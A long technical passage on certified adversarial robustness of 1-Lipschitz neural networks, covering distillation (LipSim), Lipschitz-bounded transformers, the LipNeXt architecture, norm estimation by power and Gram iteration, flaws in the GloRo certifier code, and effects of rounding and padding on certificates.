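Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the student is 1-Lipschitz by construction and the teacher is discarded after training, the teacher's Lipschitz constant doesn't matter. The student keeps some of what the teacher learned in pretraining, but it doesn't reuse the pretrained weights.

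Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, did this for image similarity. Their main teacher, DreamSim, combines features from three pretrained Vision Transformers: DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP. The student has 20 convolutional and 7 fully connected SLL layers. They trained it to match DreamSim's features on ImageNet without labels, then trained it further on human judgments of similarity.

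The task is to decide which of two images, x₀ and x₁, is more similar to a reference image x. The student f produces features of length 1, and the similarity is their inner product. The margin M is therefore the size of

f(x) · (f(x₁) − f(x₀)).

A perturbation δ of the reference moves f(x) by at most ‖δ‖, so it changes this number by at most ‖δ‖ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖. The certified radius is therefore M / ‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖, assuming x₀ and x₁ stay fixed.

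DreamSim agrees with the human judgments in 96.2% of cases, but in only 46.3% under an attack of size 0.5. The most robust DreamSim student reaches 82.9% without an attack. Its certified accuracy is 66.4% at 36/255, 44.9% at 72/255 and 23.5% at 108/255. There are only two possible answers, so a rule that ignores the reference image would be right about half the time if both are equally common, and changes to that image couldn't affect it. Only the student's certified accuracy at 36/255 is higher than this baseline.

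The student may be far more robust than its certificates guarantee. The version with the highest accuracy on unperturbed images, 85.6%, has a certified accuracy of 11.2% for perturbations of size 108/255 (about 0.42), but its accuracy was still 82.9% under an attack of size 0.5. Either the certificates are loose or the attack missed many harmful perturbations.

Some of the student's error in matching the teacher is unavoidable. If two images are 0.1 apart and the teacher's features for them are 0.5 apart, a 1-Lipschitz student's features can be at most 0.1 apart, so its errors on the two images must add up to at least 0.4. Hu and colleagues report that Lipschitz networks tend to underfit, which probably also makes a large teacher harder to imitate.

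### Retrofits in 2025 and 2026

Very few large pretrained models have a deterministic certificate, and nobody appears to have published one for a complete vision-language model. Recent work mostly addresses related problems. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) applies the margin certificate to pretrained classifiers to detect attacks, which doesn't require lowering their Lipschitz constants. LipShiFT, by Menon and colleagues, is a redesigned network rather than a retrofit of a pretrained one.

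The closest result for a vision-language model still comes from LipSim, which trained a student network to imitate OpenCLIP's image encoder. The student's best certified accuracy on the same two-way similarity task is 64.8% at a perturbation radius of 36/255, with 81.3% ordinary accuracy. The certificate does not cover OpenCLIP or its matching of images to text.

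## How well do large networks perform when trained under a strict bound?

Lowering a pretrained model's Lipschitz bound usually leaves the bound too large or uncertain. Two recent projects instead trained large networks under a bound from the first step. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept attention and a form of skip connection, and worked mainly with text. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, is an image classifier without attention or skip connections, and its largest version has two billion parameters.

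### Keeping a transformer's tokens short

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant as long as its input tokens have bounded norms. Standard transformers bound these norms with layer normalization, whose own Lipschitz constant can reach 1,000. Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalization and limited the size of the weights instead.

They measure a token by its root-mean-square (RMS) length, which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of coordinates. A token with 768 coordinates, each 1 or −1, has a Euclidean length of 27.7 and an RMS length of 1. The distance between two inputs is the largest RMS distance between corresponding tokens, and the norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply RMS length.

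Every token starts with an RMS length of at most 1. If all weight norms are at most 1, no branch g can output a longer token. An ordinary skip connection could still double the length, so the network uses a weighted average instead:

((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) g(x),

where N is the number of branches, 24 in the larger models. The average of two tokens is never longer than the longer of them, and if g is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole block. In the 2016 ResNet experiment, halving the skip connection 54 times left almost nothing of the direct signal. Here, a share of (23/24)²⁴, or about 36%, survives all 24 branches.

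Attention needs two further changes. The layer divides its scores by d, the dimension of the queries, instead of √d, and multiplies its output by 1/3. Let ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ be the largest RMS lengths among the queries, keys and values. Newhouse and colleagues prove that, before the factor of 1/3, small changes to them move the attention output by at most

max(1, ‖v‖ max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)) · (‖Δq‖ + ‖Δk‖ + ‖Δv‖).

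When no length exceeds 1, the first factor is 1. The queries, keys and values each change no more than the tokens do, so the sum is at most three times the change in the tokens, and the factor of 1/3 makes the layer 1-Lipschitz. The bound has no √n because the change in the tokens is measured by the token that moves furthest.

With all norms at 1, attention scores lie between −1 and 1, so attention can no longer concentrate sharply on a few tokens. Larger weight norms allow sharper attention, but they also allow longer token vectors and a larger Lipschitz constant.

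### Holding the weight norms down

The usual optimizer, AdamW, doesn't limit the spectral norm of a weight update. Muon, a newer optimizer, makes the singular values within each update roughly equal, so the update's spectral norm is at most the learning rate η.

This turns even ordinary weight decay into a strict limit. Weight decay multiplies a matrix by 1 − λη at each step, where λ sets its strength, and the update then adds at most η to the norm. A norm w can't grow any further once

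w(1 − λη) + η = w,

which gives w = 1/λ. With λ = 0.5, a norm that starts below 2 stays below 2.

Weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same factor, although only the largest could exceed the limit. Newhouse and colleagues therefore designed a "spectral soft cap", which replaces each singular value x with x − αx³ and then applies x + αx³ to the result. With α = 0.1, it lowers a singular value of 1 to 0.973 and leaves one of 0.1 practically unchanged. The method needs only matrix multiplications, since the singular values of WWᵀW are the cubes of W's. At each step, a solver finds the smallest α that offsets the largest possible update.

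The researchers compared constraint methods in 2,400 training runs on small networks. Both weight decay and spectral normalization, which divides a matrix by its norm, reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW. On CIFAR-10, spectral normalization, the soft cap and a harder version of the cap all came within one percentage point of the accuracy of Muon with plain weight decay.

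### From Shakespeare to internet text

A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may be poorly tuned.

The same approach worked much less well on internet text, where the task is to predict the next token and the network has 145 million parameters:

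| Network | Limit on weight norms | Training tokens | Accuracy | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 10 |
| Constrained (soft cap) | 8 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 10¹¹⁰ |
| Constrained | 16 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 10²⁶⁴ |
| LipsFormer design | none | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 10¹³⁰ |
| Tuned baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | none |

Matching the baseline took four times as much text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The network with a bound of 10 is a poor language model. Its loss of 5.05 means it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.6%, compared with 3.8% for the baseline.

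The bound grows so quickly because the limit on token length no longer holds once weight norms exceed 1. With weight norms capped at 16, an MLP can make a token up to about 227 times as long, which the weighted average reduces to about 10 times. The 11 MLPs before the last attention layer can therefore lengthen tokens by a factor of about 10¹¹, even if attention adds nothing. The attention bound contains the square of token length, so the last attention layer alone can contribute a factor of about 10²².

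Activations don't grow anywhere near this much on ordinary text. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the network with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The bound is probably very loose, but activation sizes can't show by how much, because small activations can still change a lot when the input changes slightly. The weight limits did make training stable, since the same architecture diverged without them.

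The stated formula also contains a small error. The MLPs use GELU divided by its largest slope, 1.1289, which already makes the activation 1-Lipschitz, but the formula for their Lipschitz bound divides by 1.1289 again. With weight norms of 1, correcting this raises the total bound by about 6%, from 10 to about 10.6, for example.

### What a bound of 10 would certify

The bound applies to the token embeddings, not to the text. Replacing one word with another moves an embedding by an RMS distance of about 1.4 if the two embeddings are perpendicular, so a useful certificate for text would have to cover changes of that size.

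A bound of 10 falls far short of this. RMS length averages over coordinates, so a small RMS change in the scores of 50,000 possible tokens can hide a large change in one of them. With 768 coordinates per embedding, the equivalent Euclidean bound for the scores at one position is

10 · √(50,000/768) ≈ 81.

A margin of 10 would then certify robustness to shifts of up to about 0.087, or 0.3% of an embedding's length. Newhouse and colleagues report no certified accuracy for their transformers.

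For image classifiers, the conversion instead lowers the bound, because they have many inputs and few outputs. The same researchers trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 15.2. Since it maps 3,072 inputs to ten scores, its Euclidean bound is 15.2 · √(10/3,072), or about 0.87. They compared it with a network trained with AdamW that had the same 45% accuracy but a bound of 7,619, or about 435 in Euclidean terms. As attacks grew stronger, the tightly bounded network lost accuracy more slowly. However, its accuracy without an attack is far below that of the convolutional networks, and the study doesn't include a Vision Transformer.

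### The LipNeXt block

LipNeXt represents an image as a grid of positions with C channels each. For an input X, one block computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

The pattern p, which marks each position, and the bias b are learned, and neither affects distances. R and M are orthogonal C × C matrices that mix the channels at each position, S shifts some channels to neighbouring positions, and σ is the nonlinearity. Because p is the same for every image, the sum X + p is not a skip connection. The block also has no attention.

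S moves one sixteenth of the channels in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. Channels that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the other. R determines which combinations of channels move, and Rᵀ then reverses the mixing. In a test on CIFAR-10, removing the shift lowered CRA at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the blocks could no longer combine information from different positions. Shifting all the channels lowered it to 67.4%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about where features came from.

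The nonlinearity, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5 and a suitable rotation before and after, it equals MaxMin. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns (2, 5) into (−3, 7)/√2, the absolute value gives (3, 7)/√2, and the reverse rotation gives (5, 2). The value of β matters little, with CRA at 72.9% for 0.5, 73.2% for the default of 0.75 and 72.5% for 1.

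Every block preserves the length of a small change to its input, except where a channel is exactly zero. Orthogonal matrices and shifts preserve all distances, and the absolute value only flips signs. Gradients therefore keep their length too, which probably explains why networks of up to 128 such blocks can train without skip connections.

After the last block, L2 pooling reduces each channel to the Euclidean norm of its values over all positions. This norm can't change by more than the values do, so the pooling is 1-Lipschitz. Average pooling over 49 positions has a Lipschitz constant of 1/7. Multiplying its output by 7 would raise the constant to 1, but a change at a single position would still shrink to a seventh of its size. L2 pooling passes on such a change in full if the channel is zero everywhere else.

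### Why the block uses shifts

A depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately, is the usual way to combine neighbouring positions with little computation. Hu and colleagues justify the shift by proving that a depthwise convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel and may flip its sign.

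The theorem holds for kernels that are small compared with the image, and two test images are enough to show why. An image with one pixel of value 1 produces a copy of the kernel, so the squared entries of the kernel must add up to 1. Now suppose that the kernel has several nonzero entries in a row, the first being a and the last c. Place two pixels of value 1 so that the last entry of one copy lands on the first entry of the other, with no other overlap. The input has squared length 2, but the output has squared length

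2 + 2ac.

Since ac isn't zero, the convolution has changed a length. The same argument works in two dimensions if the image is at least 2k − 1 positions wide and high for a k × k kernel.

The published theorem omits this size condition and is false without it. For example, in a row of four positions with wrap-around edges, the kernel ½(1, 1, 1, −1) preserves all distances although it has four nonzero entries. The proof misses such cases because it assumes equality in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality without showing that it holds. The gap hardly matters for LipNeXt, since practical kernels are small and the shift preserves distances anyway. The theorem also doesn't cover convolutions that mix channels, which can preserve distances with larger kernels.

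### Updating orthogonal matrices directly

Most earlier orthogonal layers compute their matrix from unconstrained parameters every time the network runs during training. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix itself and updates it by a small rotation,

W ← W exp(A), with Aᵀ = −A.

The exponential of such a matrix A is orthogonal, so W stays orthogonal. Computing it exactly is slow, but a large network uses a small learning rate, which makes A small. When the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses

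I + A + A²/2,

and it adds further terms for larger A.

In two dimensions, an update at that limit changes lengths by about 2 parts in 10 million. A thousand such updates could add up to 0.02%, so the method replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each epoch. Every few steps, it also goes back and applies only half of the accumulated rotation, which steadies training. Leaving out either correction lowered CRA on CIFAR-10 by less than a point at a radius of 36/255 and by up to 1.6 points at larger radii.

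### Results on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the two usual radii, with a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius. The table includes LiResNet, a version of LiResNet with extra orthogonal layers from the *Recipe* paper, and Lai and co-authors' BRONet. BRONet builds orthogonal convolutions from reflections, which flip the sign of part of a vector and leave the rest unchanged.

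| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, 36/255 | CRA, 36/255 | Clean, radius 1 | CRA, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet, extended | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
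| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt has the highest figures in every column, but the networks compared differ greatly in size. At 36/255, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt leads BRONet with generated images by only 0.5 points, with about 23 times as many parameters. Its lead over BRONet without generated images is 3.6 points, but it is unclear from the table how much of that comes from the design.

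Results on smaller datasets allow a fairer comparison because the models are similar in size. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt with 64 million parameters has a CRA of 71.2%, against 70.6% for BRONet with 68 million. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same LipNeXt reaches 32.0%, while a BRONet with 75 million parameters reaches 29.0%. The LipNeXt design therefore helps, but its advantage in these comparisons is between 0.6 and 3 percentage points.

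LipNeXt's more practical advantage is speed. Its one-billion-parameter version takes 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. LipNeXt is faster partly because it can train in low precision.

At radius 1, LipNeXt is still well behind the 37% and 54% certified accuracy that randomized smoothing reached in 2019 and 2022. The gap at that radius is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the extended LiResNet has a certified robust accuracy of 35.1% and the best smoothing result in Hu and colleagues' 2023 comparison is 39.8%.

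### Width and depth

To measure the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for a radius of 1. They first varied the number of channels in a network of 32 blocks:

| Width | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
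| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each step doubles the number of parameters and adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points of CRA, with no sign of slowing. On all 1,000 classes, the step from one to two billion parameters adds 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

Extra depth brings smaller gains. With the width fixed at 2,048, the results were:

| Blocks | Clean accuracy | CRA at radius 1 |
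|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

CRA stops rising after 64 blocks, according to this table. (The clean accuracy for 8 blocks is out of line with the rest and may be a misprint.) But the paper gives two different figures for the deepest network, which has 128 blocks of width 2,048. Its CRA is 26.8% in this table and 28.9% in another, which compares five network shapes with about a billion parameters each. If the higher figure is correct, the last doubling of depth added 2.0 points and CRA had not levelled off. In the second table, 32 blocks did best at 30.0%, while 8 blocks reached 28.6%, so the shape of the network matters less than its size.

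### Where the missing accuracy goes

Unconstrained networks classify ImageNet far more accurately than networks trained under a strict bound. The 34-layer ResNet of 2015 reached a validation accuracy of about 75%, about 18 points above the 57.0% of the largest LipNeXt, which has roughly a hundred times as many parameters. The ViT-Large that Gupta and Verma started from reached 82.6%, and the best unconstrained models, trained on far more data, had passed 90% by 2022.

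Much of the drop in accuracy depends on the radius the network is trained for. The two LipNeXt networks with two billion parameters have the same design, the same bound of 1 and the same training images, but the one trained for radius 1 is 16 points less accurate on clean images. The extended LiResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also falls, from 87.0% at a target radius of 0.25 to 68.1% at a radius of 1. Brau and colleagues describe how the loss function controls this trade-off. A larger offset requires a larger margin from every image, and a higher temperature, which smooths the loss function, raises CRA at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

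This doesn't explain the 18 points missing even at the small radius. Training LipNeXt with no required margin would show how much the constraint alone lowers accuracy, but Hu and colleagues report no such run. In principle, a bound of 1 doesn't lower accuracy, since scaling all the scores by the same positive factor changes no prediction. The limits on individual layers could still make good solutions harder to reach.

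More training data improves CRA. Brau and colleagues report Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points. Generated images raised BRONet's CRA on ImageNet by 3.1 points. On CIFAR-10, the extended LiResNet reached 69.2% with real images alone, 75.4% with generated images alone, and 78.1% with three generated images for every real one.

Training only on generated images surprisingly gives better results than training only on real ones, even though the test images are real. In the *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues argue that generated images are easier on average, so the network uses less of its limited capacity on outliers and images near the decision boundary. But a generator can also supply far more images than the 50,000 in the real training set, and the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement comes from easier images or from more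 of them.

Other results suggest that the amount of training data matters. Prach (2025), in *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks*, shows that a 1-Lipschitz network can robustly overfit the CIFAR-10 training set, so capacity isn't always the limit. LipNeXt also shows signs of overfitting. Without generated images, increasing its size from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its CRA on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 but lowered it at 108/255, from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated images, increasing its size from 256 to 512 million parameters raised CRA at all three radii, including from 79.2% to 81.7% at 36/255. Larger networks therefore seem to need more data to benefit from their size.

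Generated images may help less on ImageNet. The *Recipe* paper more than doubled the training set by adding 2 million of them to about 1.3 million real images. CRA rose by only 3.3 points, and part of that gain came from the extra layers. No one has measured how much doubling the real ImageNet data would add.

Greater size alone is unlikely to close the gap. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised its clean accuracy at the small radius by 1.1 points. At that rate, matching the 34-layer ResNet would take about 16 more doublings, or more than 100 trillion parameters.

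The choice of activation function seems to matter much less. Prach proved that the usual activation limits what 1-Lipschitz networks can represent and designed a new activation without this limit, but it barely improved accuracy.

Robustness is hard to achieve even without a Lipschitz bound, which explains part of the gap. Brau and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network with no such bound that reached only 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, even after training on 300 million generated images. One reason, according to Prach's thesis, is that images in the standard datasets barely differ along some directions, yet a classifier that uses only those directions can still be very accurate. An ordinary network can use these small differences, but a robust one can't rely on them because a small perturbation can erase them.

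## Does the computed bound hold on a real machine?

The guarantees for LipNeXt and similar networks are theorems about exact matrices and exact arithmetic. But Brau and colleagues define certifiability as a property established by computation on the deployed model, which uses rounded numbers. If the computed Lipschitz constant is even slightly below the true one, the certified radius can be too large and the guarantee false.

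### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of W as the ratio ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ for a single vector v. In exact arithmetic, this ratio can't exceed the norm and usually reaches it only in the limit.

Progress is slow when the two largest singular values are close. Let W be the diagonal 2 × 2 matrix with entries 2 and 1.9, and start from v = (1, 1). Each round replaces v with WᵀWv, which multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 3.61. After k rounds, the estimate is

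√((4 + 3.61c)/(1 + c)), where c = (3.61/4)²ᵏ.

Three rounds give 1.965, which is 1.7% too low. A layer that divides W by this estimate has a true norm of about 1.018 instead of 1, and a chain of 32 such layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1.75. With a margin of 1, a designer who assumes the chain's constant is 1 would report a radius of 0.71, but the true constant supports only 0.41.

An unlucky starting vector can make the error larger. Starting from (0, 1), the vector stays on the second axis, so the estimate stays at 1.9 and the radius for 32 layers is 5.2 times too large. A random starting vector almost never lies exactly on that axis, but one close to it needs many more rounds to converge.

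Larger matrices show the same error. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* tests power iteration on random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The estimate was 3.3% too low on average after 10 rounds and 0.14% too low after 100. Over 32 layers, errors of this size would inflate a certified radius by factors of about 2.9 and 1.05. Convex potential layers and LiResNet use power iteration, so their certificates are strict only if the final estimates allow for the remaining error.

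### Gram iteration approaches it from above

Gram iteration starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the largest singular value. For the 2 × 2 example, it is √(4 + 3.61), or about 2.76.

The method then replaces W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value, and takes the square root of the new Frobenius norm. Repeating this t times gives the bound

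(σ₁^q + σ₂^q + …)^(1/q), with q = 2^(t+1),

where the σ's are the singular values of W. The largest singular value dominates the sum more and more as q doubles, and the result is an upper bound at every step. The table compares the two methods on the example.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Radius for 32 layers | Gram iteration | Radius for 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.956 | 2.05 times too large | 2.321 | 118 times too small |
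| 3 | 1.965 | 1.75 times too large | 2.046 | 2.07 times too small |
| 5 | 1.974 | 1.52 times too large | 2.001 | 1.02 times too small |
| 10 | 1.989 | 1.20 times too large | 2.000 | almost exact |

Unlike power iteration, Gram iteration gives a valid certificate even when stopped early, though a weaker one. Each round multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector, but graphics processors do this quickly. On the random matrices, 10 rounds took about 2 milliseconds and overestimated the norm by less than 0.001%. The entries would soon overflow without rescaling, so the program divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm in every round and has to restore those factors at the end.

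An upper bound doesn't have to lower certified accuracy. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) used Gram iteration to compute tighter scales for a small SLL network. The network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 36/255 rose from 62.8% to 63.5%.

### Flaws in the GloRo code

Even a correct formula can fail in code. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes GloRo, which certifies predictions by adding an "abstain" output to the network. For each rival class, the program adds the rival's score to the most that the rival could gain on the winning class within the radius ε. The largest of these sums is the abstain score, and the prediction is certified only if the winning class's score exceeds it.

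In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to make the reference implementation certify predictions that are not robust.

The first involves power iteration, where the code adds 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless for vectors of ordinary length, but it distorts the result when the weights are tiny. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the estimate was about 6% too low.

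Tobler and colleagues turned this into an attack. They trained an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST) to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel, so the true Lipschitz constant stays about the same. But the code increasingly underestimated the norm of the shrinking layer, while the different method it used for the last layer accounted for every doubling.

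The program eventually reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, about 11 times the usual 36/255. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. Someone could publish such a model online, and anyone who checked it with the GloRo code would believe it was robust.

The second flaw is that the code, which should exclude only the winning class from the list of rivals, excludes every class whose score equals the winner's. If all scores are equal, no rivals remain, and the program certifies the prediction at any radius. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, where an arbitrarily small change can alter the class. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by searching for an input that makes every score zero.

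The third flaw comes from rounding. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest normal 32-bit number, the code computed a Lipschitz bound of zero and certified everything.

### What the verified certifier proves

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Its main theorem applies to the code itself. If the program certifies an output at radius ε, no change of length ε or less can alter the top class of any input that produces that output.

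The program avoids rounding errors by calculating with exact fractions. It computes the norms with Gram iteration, cutting long decimals to 16 places to keep the calculation manageable, then adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with Heron's method, which approaches the answer from above. The proof assumes a few standard facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and that the Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm.

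On networks trained with GloRo's method, the verified and unverified programs give nearly the same results. For an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, the verified program certifies 95.74% of predictions and the unverified one 95.76%. For a CIFAR-10 network at 0.141, the certified accuracies are 35.95% and 36.17%. So the flaws matter most when someone exploits them, at least in small networks like these. In a deeper network, errors in the norms would compound over more layers.

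The verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which leaves out every ResNet and Vision Transformer. Its CIFAR-10 network has only 57.7% standard accuracy, and computing its Lipschitz bounds took 19 hours on a laptop. Certifying each output then takes about 8 milliseconds.

### Rounding inside the network

The theorem also assumes that the network computes its scores exactly. Real networks round after almost every operation, so the deployed function differs slightly from the one in the proof. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for perturbations that exploit this difference and found adversarial examples inside certified radii for up to 23% of the MNIST images they tried with a linear classifier and up to 15% with a neural network. These figures are for the weaker of their two threat models, which compute the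 size of a perturbation differently.

A certificate can allow for rounding if one can prove that it never changes any score by more than some amount τ. The true margin at the original image is then at least M − 2τ, where M is the computed margin. Rounding at the perturbed image can take away another 2τ, so the certified radius becomes

(M − 4τ) / (√2 L).

With 32-bit numbers, τ is usually tiny, but the 16-bit format bfloat16, which LipNeXt uses for training, keeps only about two to three decimal digits. Rounding a score between 1 and 2 can change it by up to 0.004. With L = 1, a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2, and four such errors add up to 8% of that margin. This counts only the final rounding of each score, and errors from earlier layers would add to the total.

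### Matrices that are only nearly orthogonal

LipNeXt's bound of 1 also assumes that its matrices are exactly orthogonal, but its shortened series for the matrix exponential only keeps them close. If A describes a rotation by a small angle θ in some plane, I + A + A²/2 multiplies lengths in that plane by

√(1 + θ⁴/4),

which is always above 1. The error therefore always goes in the unsafe direction. LipNeXt multiplies by three such matrices in each of its 32 blocks, so if each had drifted by 0.02%, the whole network's constant could reach about 1.02.

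If training stops after a whole number of epochs, the final weights should be free of most of this drift, because the published algorithm returns the matrices it corrected at the end of the last epoch.

But storing or using the corrected matrix in bfloat16 would introduce a new error. For example, a 30-degree rotation has entries 0.5 and 0.8660 (up to sign). Bfloat16 represents 0.5 exactly but rounds 0.8660 to 0.8672, which gives the matrix a norm of 1.001. If all 96 factors had this norm and their errors compounded fully, the network's Lipschitz constant would be about 1.10. Hu and colleagues say they train in bfloat16, but they don't say which precision they use for certification, and they report no norms for the final matrices.

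For the certificates to count as strict, someone would have to bound the norm of every matrix exactly as the network uses it, after any rounding, and replace the assumed constant of 1 with the product of these bounds. Gram iteration is slow here because all the singular values are nearly equal. For an orthogonal matrix of width 4,096, ten rounds still give 1.004. A better bound compares WᵀW with the identity:

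‖W‖² ≤ 1 + ‖WᵀW − I‖_F,

where the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm. The calculation itself needs enough precision to make its own rounding negligible. The check would also have to cover the final classifier and include an allowance for rounding in the scores.

The corrections would probably be small. The CRA of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 falls from 73.2% at 36/255 to 58.8% at 72/255. If it falls linearly between these radii, a Lipschitz constant of 1.02 would lower the CRA at 36/255 by about 0.3 percentage points, and a constant of 1.10 would lower it by about 1.4. Corrections of this size wouldn't undermine the overall result, but they could reverse a close comparison, such as LipNeXt's lead of 0.5 points over BRONet on ImageNet.

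### Input standardization

Many image classifiers standardize each colour channel before the first layer by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't affect distances. On ImageNet, the standard deviation is typically near 0.225 for pixel values from 0 to 1, so the division multiplies distances by about 4.4.

A certificate for changes to the pixels has to include the factor from standardizing the images. Suppose a network is 1-Lipschitz from its first layer onwards and has a margin of 0.2. The formula gives a radius of 36/255 for standardized images, which is only about 8/255 in pixel values. If the channels have different standard deviations, the smallest one gives the safe factor.

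Standardization doesn't make a network less robust when the calculation includes it. Dividing by 0.225 also moves images of different classes 4.4 times further apart, so the margins can be larger by the same factor. The error is counting the larger margins while leaving the division out of the Lipschitz constant.

### Padding

A convolution also needs values from beyond the edge of the image. Zero padding fills these positions with zeros, while circular padding wraps around to the opposite edge. Circular padding makes the norm easier to compute, because a Fourier transform splits the convolution into many small matrices. But most convolutional networks use zero padding, and the convolution's norm can be larger with zero padding than with circular padding.

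On a row of three positions, the kernel (−1, 2, −1) doubles each value and subtracts its two neighbours. The norm of this convolution is 3 with circular padding and 2 + √2, or about 3.41, with zero padding. For example, zero padding turns the input (1, −1, 1) into (3, −4, 3), whose Euclidean length is about 3.37 times as large. The kernel stretches alternating signs most, and circular padding interrupts that pattern by making the two positive ends neighbours.

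Computing a layer's norm with zero padding can also make a certificate false if the layer actually uses circular padding. With four positions and the kernel (1, 1, 1), the computed norm would be about 2.62, but the layer's true norm is 3.

In trained networks, the difference between circular and zero padding is usually small. For one layer of an ImageNet ResNet-18, *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* lists a norm of 4.39 with circular padding and 4.41 with zero padding. But if 32 layers all had this discrepancy, it would compound and make the radius about 16% too large.

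Delattre and colleagues give a correction factor that turns the bound for circular padding into one for zero padding, but their proof seems to omit a factor of 2. They apply a sampling theorem to a polynomial of degree d. On an n × n image, the theorem's error term for that polynomial is 2d/n, but their correction uses d/n. For a 3 × 3 kernel, a 224 × 224 image and three Gram rounds, the published factor is about 1.005, and the theorem as they state it would give about 1.010.

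Delattre and colleagues also give a version of Gram iteration that works directly on the kernel and bounds the zero-padded norm without this correction. For the kernel (−1, 2, −1), it gives a bound of 4, which holds for a row of any length.

Another safe method is to compute the circular norm for a slightly larger image. If the extra positions contain zeros, wrapping around brings in only zeros, so circular convolution gives the same values at the original positions as zero padding. Adding the zeros and discarding the extra outputs can't increase distances. For the row of three, one extra position is enough, and the circular norm for four positions is 4, which is above 3.41.

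In LipNeXt, the choice of padding affects accuracy but not whether the bound holds. A shift with zero padding discards the values that leave the image, which can't increase the distance between two inputs. Switching from circular to zero padding lowered LipNeXt's CRA on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.6%.
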